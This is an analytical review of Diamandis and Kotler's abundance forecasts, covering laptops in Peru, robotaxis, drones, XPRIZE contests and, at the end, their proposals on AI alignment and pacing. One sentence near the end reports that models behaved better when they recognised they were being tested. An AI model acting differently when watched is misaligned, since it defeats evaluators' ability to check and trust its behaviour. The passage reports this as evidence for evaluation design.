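Nicholas Negroponte, the computer scientist who founded One Laptop per Child, expected to distribute hundreds of millions of laptops. Ames (2021), in *One Laptop per Child can't bridge the digital divide*, counts just under three million sold, about a million of them to Peru. The Peruvian government spent more than $200 million in the first five years.

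The best evidence on whether the laptops worked also comes from Peru, because researchers there assigned schools to the program at random. In the first trial, which covered 318 rural primary schools, children with laptops used computers much more after 15 months but did no better in mathematics or language. They showed some signs of better abstract reasoning, which the official who ran the program called spectacular.

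A second trial ran for ten years, which addressed the fair objection that 15 months was too short for teachers to learn how to use a new tool. According to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), researchers assigned 296 schools to receive laptops and 235 to a control group, then followed them through national exams and school records. The effects on test scores were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates were precise enough to rule out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics or 0.03 in reading, both tiny. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point, a barely significant result. The full study, *Laptops in the Long Run*, found no effect on finishing school or entering university.

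The control schools gradually got laptops too, reaching 0.4 per pupil by 2019, so the trial somewhat understates the difference between having laptops and having none. Even so, the benefits were small. Teachers in the program were much more likely to have been trained, but they were no better at using computers and used them only a little more in class. Pupils' skill at operating the laptop improved by 0.4 standard deviations, and the earlier hint of better reasoning did not reappear. Timothy Ogden had warned of a similar outcome in his review, in which a device reaches people without solving the surrounding problem.

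### Driverless cars, flying cars and delivery drones

In 2026 Diamandis and Kotler wrote of their transport forecasts, "Today, our prediction is reality." But they had forecast that moving people and goods would become safer, cleaner and cheaper, and the existence of the vehicles alone does not show that it has.

Driverless cars are in use, and so far they look safer than human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is a lot of evidence about safety, but the cars still account for a tiny part of transport. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so they cover 270 million miles in about 43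 minutes.

The service also has limits. On November 11 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while continuing service on city streets. Its rides were also more expensive than its competitors' in San Francisco, where Obi, a company that compares fares, found in 2025 that an average Waymo ride cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft.

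Flying cars are much further from the forecast. Diamandis and Kotler count electric aircraft that take off vertically as flying cars, although these do not drive on roads. They write that flying car companies are "operational in the Middle East and Asia". In March 2025 the Chinese company EHang won permission to carry paying passengers in a pilotless two-seat aircraft with a range of about 30 kilometres, beginning with sightseeing flights. In Dubai that year, the American company Joby made test flights for a planned air taxi service. These early steps towards a transport business have not made travel abundant.

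The claim about drones has held up best of the three. Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016 and had made about two million deliveries by early 2026. A 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health* found that Zipline's drones reached hospitals at least 79 minutes sooner than a car would have. After a year, hospitals also threw away 67 percent less expired blood because they could keep less in stock. The study did not measure deaths, so it can't confirm Diamandis and Kotler's figure of tens of thousands of lives saved. The drones used in Rwanda carry less than two kilograms, which is enough for blood and vaccines, but most freight still goes by road.

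### Has the world come closer to meeting basic needs?

The main forecast, that everyone's basic needs could be met by about 2035, is not due yet. The figures below come from the WHO and UNICEF for water, the World Bank for electricity and poverty, the Food and Agriculture Organization for hunger, and a UN estimation group for child deaths.

| Measure | Around 2012 | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| People with safely managed drinking water | 68% (2015) | 74% (2024) |
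| People with electricity | 85% (2012) | 92% (2023) |
| People who are undernourished | about 8% (2012) | 8.2% (2024) |
| People living on less than $2.15 a day | about 13% (2012) | 8.5% (2024) |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 48 (2012) | 37 (2023) |

Four of the five measures improved, but hunger did not. About 673 million people were undernourished in 2024, more than in 2012, because the population grew while the undernourished share stayed roughly level. Wars, the pandemic and high food prices undid the progress of earlier years. The World Bank has since raised its poverty line to $3 a day, and by that standard about 808 million people were extremely poor in 2025.

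None of the improvements looks exponential. Access to "safely managed" water, meaning clean water available at home when people need it, rose by six percentage points in nine years. At that pace, the remaining 26 points would take until about 2063. If the pace for electricity held, it would reach everyone around 2036, close to Diamandis and Kotler's date. But progress may slow, because most of the people still without power live in sub-Saharan Africa, where the population is growing fast and many governments have little money for grids.

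Exponential technology deserves part of the credit, most clearly for electricity. The World Bank and its partners estimated in 2024 that small solar systems, from lanterns to home kits, served about 560 million people and had provided more than half of new connections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2020 and 2022. Mobile phones have also helped the poor. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in *Science* in 2016 that M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, had lifted 194,000 households out of extreme poverty, about 2 percent of Kenyan households.

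Most of the rest came from economic growth, public spending and older technology. Rising incomes in Asia account for much of the fall in poverty. India's government paid to connect more than 25 million households to the ordinary grid after 2017. Water systems still depend largely on pipes, pumps and treatment works, which improve slowly. According to a 2024 study in *The Lancet*, vaccines were responsible for 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant deaths over fifty years, and the measles vaccine, which dates from 1963, saved the most lives. Governments and donors pay for most of those doses. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation projected that child deaths would rise that year for the first time this century, after donors cut health aid by more than a quarter.

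### How an incentive prize works

Diamandis uses incentive prizes to try to speed up technology. A sponsor sets a goal, a deadline and a way to test success, then pays the first competitor to meet the goal. Competitors raise their own money and bear the cost of failure. Diamandis took the idea from the Orteig Prize, which offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927.

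A simple model shows when this can work. Suppose n equally good teams compete and one of them is sure to win. The purse is worth P, and the winner's later sales and publicity are worth M. Each team has a one-in-n chance, so it breaks even if its cost C satisfies:

C = (P + M) ÷ n

nC = P + M

The teams together will therefore spend about as much as the purse plus the later rewards. If M is large, a small purse can attract a lot of investment, but if the invention is for people who can't pay much, M is small and the sponsor has to supply nearly all the incentive.

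A prize also needs a goal that judges can measure. It suits a problem where nobody knows who is likely to solve it and competitors can afford to try before being paid. It is poorly suited to basic research, because the sponsor can't specify the discovery in advance, and to maintenance, because the work never ends.

### Ansari: private spaceflight

Diamandis announced the first X Prize in 1996 and later named it after the Ansari family, who helped to pay for it. It offered $10 million to the first private team to build a craft for three people and fly it to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The second flight forced teams to make the craft reusable. Diamandis didn't have the $10 million, so he bought an insurance policy that would cover the prize if anyone won before the deadline.

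Burt Rutan's team won the prize on October 4, 2004, with SpaceShipOne, which had cost the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen about $25 million. The prize drew more than $100 million in spending from the 26 competing teams, over ten times its $10 million purse. In the model, that means the teams valued success at about $90 million more than the purse, unless they were overconfident or simply wanted to go to space. The prize remains the foundation's best evidence for the method.

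Richard Branson's Virgin Galactic licensed the technology. An explosion during a ground test killed three of Rutan's workers in 2007, and a crash killed a test pilot in 2014. The company did not carry paying customers until June 2023, nearly nineteen years after the prize, and tickets cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Going up to 100 kilometres is also much easier than going into orbit:

energy to rise 100 km ≈ 9.8 × 100,000 ≈ 1 million joules per kilogram

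energy of orbital speed ≈ ½ × 7,800² ≈ 30 million joules per kilogram

SpaceX, the company that did most to make reaching orbit cheaper, grew through private investment and NASA contracts. NASA paid in stages as SpaceX met agreed milestones, so the company did not have to finance the whole project before receiving any money.

### Tricorder: a doctor in a box

In January 2012 the foundation and the charity of the chipmaker Qualcomm offered $10 million for a portable medical device named after one in *Star Trek*. Diamandis told the TED audience that it would have to diagnose patients "better than a team of board-certified doctors". He imagined it reading the genes of an unknown virus in a remote village and alerting American authorities in time to stop a pandemic.

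The final rules required less, but a kit weighing under five pounds still had to identify 13 conditions, including diabetes, pneumonia and sleep apnea, and track five vital signs, with no health worker present. More than 300 teams registered. In April 2017 the foundation gave about $2.5 million to Final Frontier Medical Devices, a small group that the Pennsylvania emergency doctor Basil Harris had formed with his brothers and friends. A Taiwanese team received $1 million. The foundation had planned to give $7 million for first place, but it judged that the teams had only come close to the diagnostic targets, and it put some of the remaining money into further testing.

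Harris's device did not become a product that patients could buy. The purse did not cover clinical trials or regulatory approval, which cost far more than a prototype. The contest produced no replacement for a panel of doctors, but it helped Cloud DX, a Canadian finalist, build a useful business selling equipment for monitoring patients at home, a more modest use of similar sensors.

### Global Learning: teaching without a school

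The Global Learning XPRIZE, which began in 2014, offered $15 million in prizes for tablet software that could teach children to read, write and do arithmetic without a teacher. Five finalists received $1 million each. The foundation then tested their programs for 15 months with nearly 3,000 children in about 170 villages in the Tanga region of Tanzania. Google donated the tablets, and UNESCO and the World Food Programme helped run the trial, which included solar charging stations.

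About three-quarters of the children had never been to school, and more than 90 percent could not read a word of Swahili. By the end, that share had fallen by half. In May 2019 the foundation split the $10 million grand prize equally between Kitkit School, from a company with teams in California and South Korea, and onebillion, a British nonprofit.

This result is better than that of the Peruvian laptops, although the two can't be compared directly. Many of the Tanzanian children started from nothing, which left them more room to improve. The software also taught a fixed sequence of lessons in the children's own language, whereas the Peruvian laptops came with some 200 books and 39 applications and depended on teachers to put them to use. Still, nearly half of the Tanzanian children could not read a word after more than a year with a tablet. Malawi's government has since begun to put onebillion's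 program into public primary schools, where staff supervise the sessions. Of the three inventions, this one has reached the most people it was meant for.

### The case for prizes and the economists' doubts

Other XPRIZE contests have had mixed results. The $30 million Google Lunar XPRIZE, for landing a private rover on the Moon, expired in 2018 without a winner. In April 2025 Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize for carbon removal by spreading crushed rock, which absorbs carbon dioxide as it weathers, on small farms in India.

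One advantage of prizes is that the sponsor can keep the money if nobody wins, as happened with the lunar contest's grand prize when no team reached the Moon. An ordinary research grant pays for failures too. Prizes also let in outsiders whom a grant committee might reject, such as an emergency doctor working with his brothers. There is some historical evidence that prizes direct invention. The economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of contests run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839, and found that patents increased in the fields the society chose. Its medals had a stronger effect than its money, which suggests that competitors care a lot about publicity.

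Economists question the spending that enthusiasts count as a success. If 26 teams spend $100 million to solve one problem, much of that work may be duplicated. Competitors also have to pay their costs up front, which favours those with a rich backer, as Rutan had. Fiona Murray and three colleagues studied a $10 million X Prize for efficient cars and found that the competitors had many motives besides the purse, and that the organisers had to keep managing them.

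The Tricorder competition shows another limit of prizes for prototypes, which pay out before anyone has to manufacture the invention or get it to patients. An advance market commitment pays for use instead. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of vaccines that poor countries bought against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, but the companies earned the extra money only when a country ordered doses, so they had a reason to build the factories.

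## What do the authors now promise from AI, and how do they answer its dangers?

In 2012 Diamandis and Kotler counted artificial intelligence as one of ten fast-improving technologies. By 2026 it had become their main reason to expect abundance and the main danger they had to address.

### The 2012 appendix

Diamandis and Kotler left the dangers of technology to an appendix, "Dangers of the Exponentials". In the 2014 edition it starts on page 321, after the charts, and runs twelve pages. It starts from a 2000 *Wired* essay in which Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, nanotechnology and genetic engineering threatened humanity and that people should give up the most dangerous research. In *Abundância*, the Brazilian edition of the book, Diamandis and Kotler (2012) agreed with Joy about the danger but disagreed with his remedy. They also admitted that their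 discussion was inadequate.

Each year at Singularity University, Diamandis led workshops that ranked possible catastrophes. The three near-term worries that usually stood out were terrorists using biotechnology, cybercrime, and the loss of jobs to robots and AI.

They preferred defences against terrorism to strict rules on genetic engineering, which they argued would create a black market, as America's ban on alcohol had done, and drive researchers abroad. They hoped for sensors that detect germs in the air and regional factories that make vaccines quickly. They also repeated advice on cybercrime from Marc Goodman, a former Los Angeles police officer who taught at the university. He wanted to hold software makers liable for security holes and create an international police force that worked online.

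Diamandis and Kotler expected robots to stock shelves and cook hamburgers within a decade. That decade has passed, and people still do most of both jobs. The two were reassured by the history of farming, which employed 90 percent of American workers in 1862 and under 2 percent by 2012, while better jobs appeared elsewhere. But they saw that machines more intelligent than people might take the new jobs too. In that case, they wrote, people could retire to art and leisure, or enhance their own minds and bodies to keep up. They conceded that nothing guaranteed a new way of sharing resources.

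Diamandis and Kotler hardly discuss alignment. Philip Rosedale, who created the virtual world Second Life, told them that superintelligent machines would probably leave human lives relatively unaffected. Yet that same year Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from Yudkowsky's group, whose main concern was alignment.

Diamandis and Kotler end the appendix by arguing that nobody can stop technology. They write that when President George W. Bush restricted embryonic stem cell research, the work moved to countries such as Sweden, Israel and South Korea.

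### Old brains and new tools

*We Are as Gods*, published in April 2026, takes its title from a line that Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote in 1968. Diamandis and Kotler compare modern technology with the miracles of the Old Testament and argue that the abundance they forecast has arrived. In their summary of the book, they point out that over a billion people gained electricity in the past twenty years and over two billion gained safe drinking water.

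They are less convincing about phones. They estimate that the functions of a modern smartphone would once have cost about $7.1 million, and conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires. But people can't sell their phones for that sum or use the supposed value to pay rent. By their own count, only about 5.5 billion people were online in 2025, too few for nearly seven billion to own smartphones. The higher number probably counts subscriptions.

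Diamandis and Kotler need to explain why people feel worse if life is so much better. They partly blame the bias towards bad news that Diamandis described in 2012. They now add that the brain saves energy by predicting what will happen next, and that rapid change makes its predictions fail. Kotler calls the result "exponential leadership syndrome", in which information overload leads to decision fatigue and then burnout. The term is his own and is not a recognised diagnosis. He recommends curiosity, methods for separating good information from bad, and working with others.

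Diamandis and Kotler give a chapter to the "dark side" of abundance, where they concede that social media has polarised people and damaged their mental health, that cheap energy has released carbon, and that AI threatens jobs. But they set aside thirty pages for charts that prove abundance and only ten for charts of its dark side. They also list facial recognition, predictive policing and autonomous weapons among the modern miracles, without asking whom these might be used against.

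Kotler and Diamandis recognise that no individual can solve these problems, and that countries and institutions have to cooperate. But they treat cooperation largely as a skill. They write that neuroscientists can now track and train its roots in the brain, and that some technologies expand empathy. They offer the race for a Covid vaccine as proof that people can cooperate globally, and note how quickly that cooperation disappeared.

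Training might help a team of executives, but it does much less for a problem such as carbon emissions, where each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. Even calm governments would each prefer others to cut first. The summary's remedies mostly affect decision-makers' state of mind and do less to change these incentives than treaties, carbon taxes and subsidies would.

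The book opens with praise for abundance from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk and other technology leaders. Musk predicts that the cost of goods and services will "trend to zero". These quotations show how far the idea has spread since 2012, but most of the speakers sell AI or invest in it. A reviewer for *Kirkus Reviews* found Diamandis and Kotler lively and provocative, but thought sceptical readers might object to their relaxed view of data collection and to the "conspicuously absent question" of who will control the technologies.

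### "Solve Everything"

Diamandis makes a more ambitious promise in *Solve Everything* (2026), a book-length online essay written with the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross. They argue that experts' attention is the last scarce resource, and that AI can supply expert reasoning at a price falling towards the cost of the electricity it uses. They therefore expect the main problems of health, energy, food and climate to be solvable by 2035, if institutions direct enough computing power at them.

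Diamandis and Wissner-Gross first want a measure of success for each field, defined so clearly that a sponsor can pay for it and rivals can't cheat. They call this a "targeting system", and it extends the logic of the XPRIZE from single inventions to whole fields. A field then moves through six stages, from "the Muddle", where nobody agrees on the rules, to "solved", where the service is as routine and reliable as tap water.

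Nine layers of organisation are supposed to carry it there. A Japanese guide, *「Solve Everything」マニフェスト*, notes that a related newsletter article lists only seven, without governance and distribution. One of their fifteen "moonshots" is to manufacture human organs on demand. For kidneys, the scheme might work like this:

| Layer | Task for manufactured kidneys | Effect of more computing |
|---|---|---|
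| Purpose | End the wait for a transplant | Little |
| Task list | Grow cells, form blood vessels, prevent rejection | Helps researchers divide up the work |
| Observation | Measure how tissue and animals respond | Speeds up analysis, but not the growth of tissue |
| Targeting system | Pay for kidneys that last, say, five years | Can't shorten the five years |
| Models | Predict which designs will work | Speeds this up most |
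| Action | Build laboratories and factories | Improves plans; construction still takes time |
| Verification | Test the organs in animals and patients | Better candidates, same follow-up |
| Governance | Obtain approval and patients' consent | Speeds up paperwork, but people still decide |
| Distribution | Find surgeons, beds and money | Some help with scheduling |

Covid vaccines show how much the slower layers matter. Moderna finished designing its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December 18.

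January 11 to December 18, 2020 = 342 days

2 ÷ 342 ≈ 0.6%

A computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The rest of the time went mainly to testing and manufacture, even though governments paid for factories in advance and companies overlapped the stages of their trials.

Diamandis and Wissner-Gross could fairly answer that about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and better models could weed out the failures beforehand. If half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. AI may well deliver some of that enormous gain. But each successful drug would still need its trial, which would have to finish by the 2035 deadline.

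Their timetable has researchers mastering biology between 2028 and 2031. If surgeons implanted the first manufactured kidneys in 2031, nobody would know until 2036 whether they lasted five years. Regulators could accept one-year results for very sick patients, so some people might have one by 2035. Ending the wait for kidneys is a larger job, because more than 90,000 Americans are waiting and U.S. hospitals transplant about 28,000 a year. Clearing the list in one year would take roughly four times as many operations.

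The essay's predictions are more plausible for mathematics and software, which Diamandis and Wissner-Gross expected AI to master by 2027. AI has made great progress in mathematics this year, partly because a program can check a proof without anyone having to build something or run a clinical trial.

Diamandis and Kotler blame most delay on the Muddle, meaning bureaucracy and institutions designed for scarcity. Much paperwork wastes time, but a permit hearing also gives neighbours a say about a power line, and a consent form lets a patient refuse an experimental organ. Faster reasoning by AI doesn't settle how much say people should have in these decisions.

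One of their safety ideas is "safety by attraction", in which worthwhile projects draw resources away from people who would misuse them. RDCO, which writes for data professionals, asks whether plentiful computing would also make attacks cheaper, and it probably would. According to the 2012 appendix, a terrorist needs only modest resources, and a well-funded cancer project does not take those away.

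### Diamandis's answer to Harari

In November 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, discussed superintelligence in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a video from Microsoft's publication The Humanist Review. On November 30, Diamandis challenged three of Harari's claims in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (2026) and set out what AI companies should do over the next 18 months.

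Diamandis's first concern is fear, which he argues shuts down the parts of the brain that plan. He also argues that societies, like motorcyclists, steer towards whatever they stare at. He says people pay ten times more attention to bad news than to good, although he and Kotler had earlier cited a study that found social media users only twice as likely to click on bad news. Panic does lead to poor planning, but societies also have to notice dangers, which was the purpose of Diamandis's own workshops on catastrophe.

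According to Diamandis, Harari said that AI companies hope to create gods and keep them as slaves, and that real gods would not stay enslaved. Diamandis replies that a superintelligence could have its own interests and still support people. He borrows AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's analogy of a mother who is far more intelligent than her infant and wants the best for it.

This shows that great intelligence and kindness can go together, but not how to build a machine that has both. Mothers' attachment to their infants evolved over millions of years. When Hinton proposed in 2025 to give AI something similar, he said he did not know how to do it technically.

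Harari also thinks people probably can't control a far more intelligent system in the long run. Diamandis begins his reply with "Maybe" and says that control alone was never the goal because alignment should come first. That largely concedes Harari's point. An aligned system would need less control, but people can't be sure they have aligned it correctly. If they haven't, they need to be able to stop the system and fix it.

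### A deliberate pace

Diamandis's practical proposals are better than his replies. He wants companies to publish the objective they give their AI, and he thinks it should be to uplift humanity by providing food, water, energy, health care and education for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long documents about how their models should behave. Diamandis's list leaves out shelter and freedom, which the 2012 definition of abundance included. A system could therefore provide everything on the list while making people's decisions for them.

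His second proposal is to "pace the frontier". He supports a plan from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who on November 22 published the company's internal measure of progress in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A lower score is better. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight scores about 2.08, while one that gives each a one in four probability scores about 1.39. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

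This would work only if all companies tested their models on the same text. The score also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers teach it to reason through problems. That later training accounts for much of the recent acceleration, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

Diamandis also likes Musk's proposal that rival companies test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, though they also have a motive to delay a competitor.

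This is a marked change from 2012, when Diamandis and Kotler called restraint the worst possible plan. A limit that companies may not cross until they meet a condition is a brake, though Diamandis distinguishes pacing from slamming on the brakes. His old stem-cell argument therefore applies, since the work may move to companies or countries that refuse to join. The case for trying is stronger with AI than with stem cells, because only a few companies can afford the most advanced training, which makes an agreement easier to reach and check.

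He also wants every leading company to disclose each quarter what share of its computing it uses for alignment. OpenAI promised 20 percent to a dedicated team in 2023 but dissolved the team the following May, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the computing. Regular disclosure would have exposed this sooner. It would need a strict definition of alignment work, since a company could otherwise count work that mainly makes its product more obedient and easier to sell.

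Finally, he calls for independent evaluators to give every leading model a standard alignment score. Existing measures cover only parts of the problem. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, and in summer 2026 it gave Anthropic the highest mark, a C+. The MASK benchmark tests honesty, and Anthropic's Petri tool automates alignment audits.

A common score would help buyers and regulators compare models, but Diamandis wants companies to compete on it as fiercely as they do on coding, which could make the score less reliable. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found in 2025 that models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested. Evaluators would have to keep some tests secret and watch how models behave in ordinary use.

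### Who would receive the abundance?

Harari's remaining objection is that abundance will go either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis calls this a false choice. He argues that an AI that wants more energy and computing has reason to help build fusion plants and solar stations in space, and that the same advances would make food, water and health care cheaper for everyone.

He is right that both could gain, but an AI's reason to build a power plant is not a reason to share the electricity. Suppose energy supply grows tenfold and people receive 5 percent of it:

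10 × 5% = 50% of what people had before

People are better off only if their share is more than a tenth. Demand from AI has already raised some electricity costs. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power capacity for 2025–26 to data centres. New plants may bring prices down later if supply grows faster than the data centres' demand.

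Diamandis adds that humanity must write AI's objectives. This is a better reply, since an AI whose objectives included people's access to the electricity would share it. But a few companies write those objectives, and even a perfectly obedient AI could send most of the gains to its owners.

The economist Pascual Restrepo examined this possibility in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, while total output keeps growing with computing power. Labour's share of national income therefore falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers. Workers need not become poorer in absolute terms, but their jobs would give them little of the new wealth.

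So far the evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records up to 2024, found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any occupation they studied. The Danish results make it very unlikely that chatbots had caused mass unemployment by then, but they can't rule out later losses or a narrower effect on people looking for a first job.

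The American finding raises a problem for *We Are as Gods*, in which Kotler and Diamandis write that abundance eliminates only "low-leverage work" and that human judgment will become more valuable. Beginners often acquire that judgment by doing routine tasks under someone experienced. If AI does those tasks instead, older professionals may prosper while young people lose their route into the profession.

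*Solve Everything* comes closer to an answer. In its picture of 2035, every citizen has a "Compute Wallet". If this gave people a lasting claim on computing power, it would address Restrepo's problem directly, because they would earn income from the machines as well as from work. The wallets would need funding. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argued in December 2025 for a steeply progressive tax on capital if AI replaces most labour. They thought governments would have to coordinate the tax internationally, because owners could otherwise move their wealth to wherever the rate was lowest.
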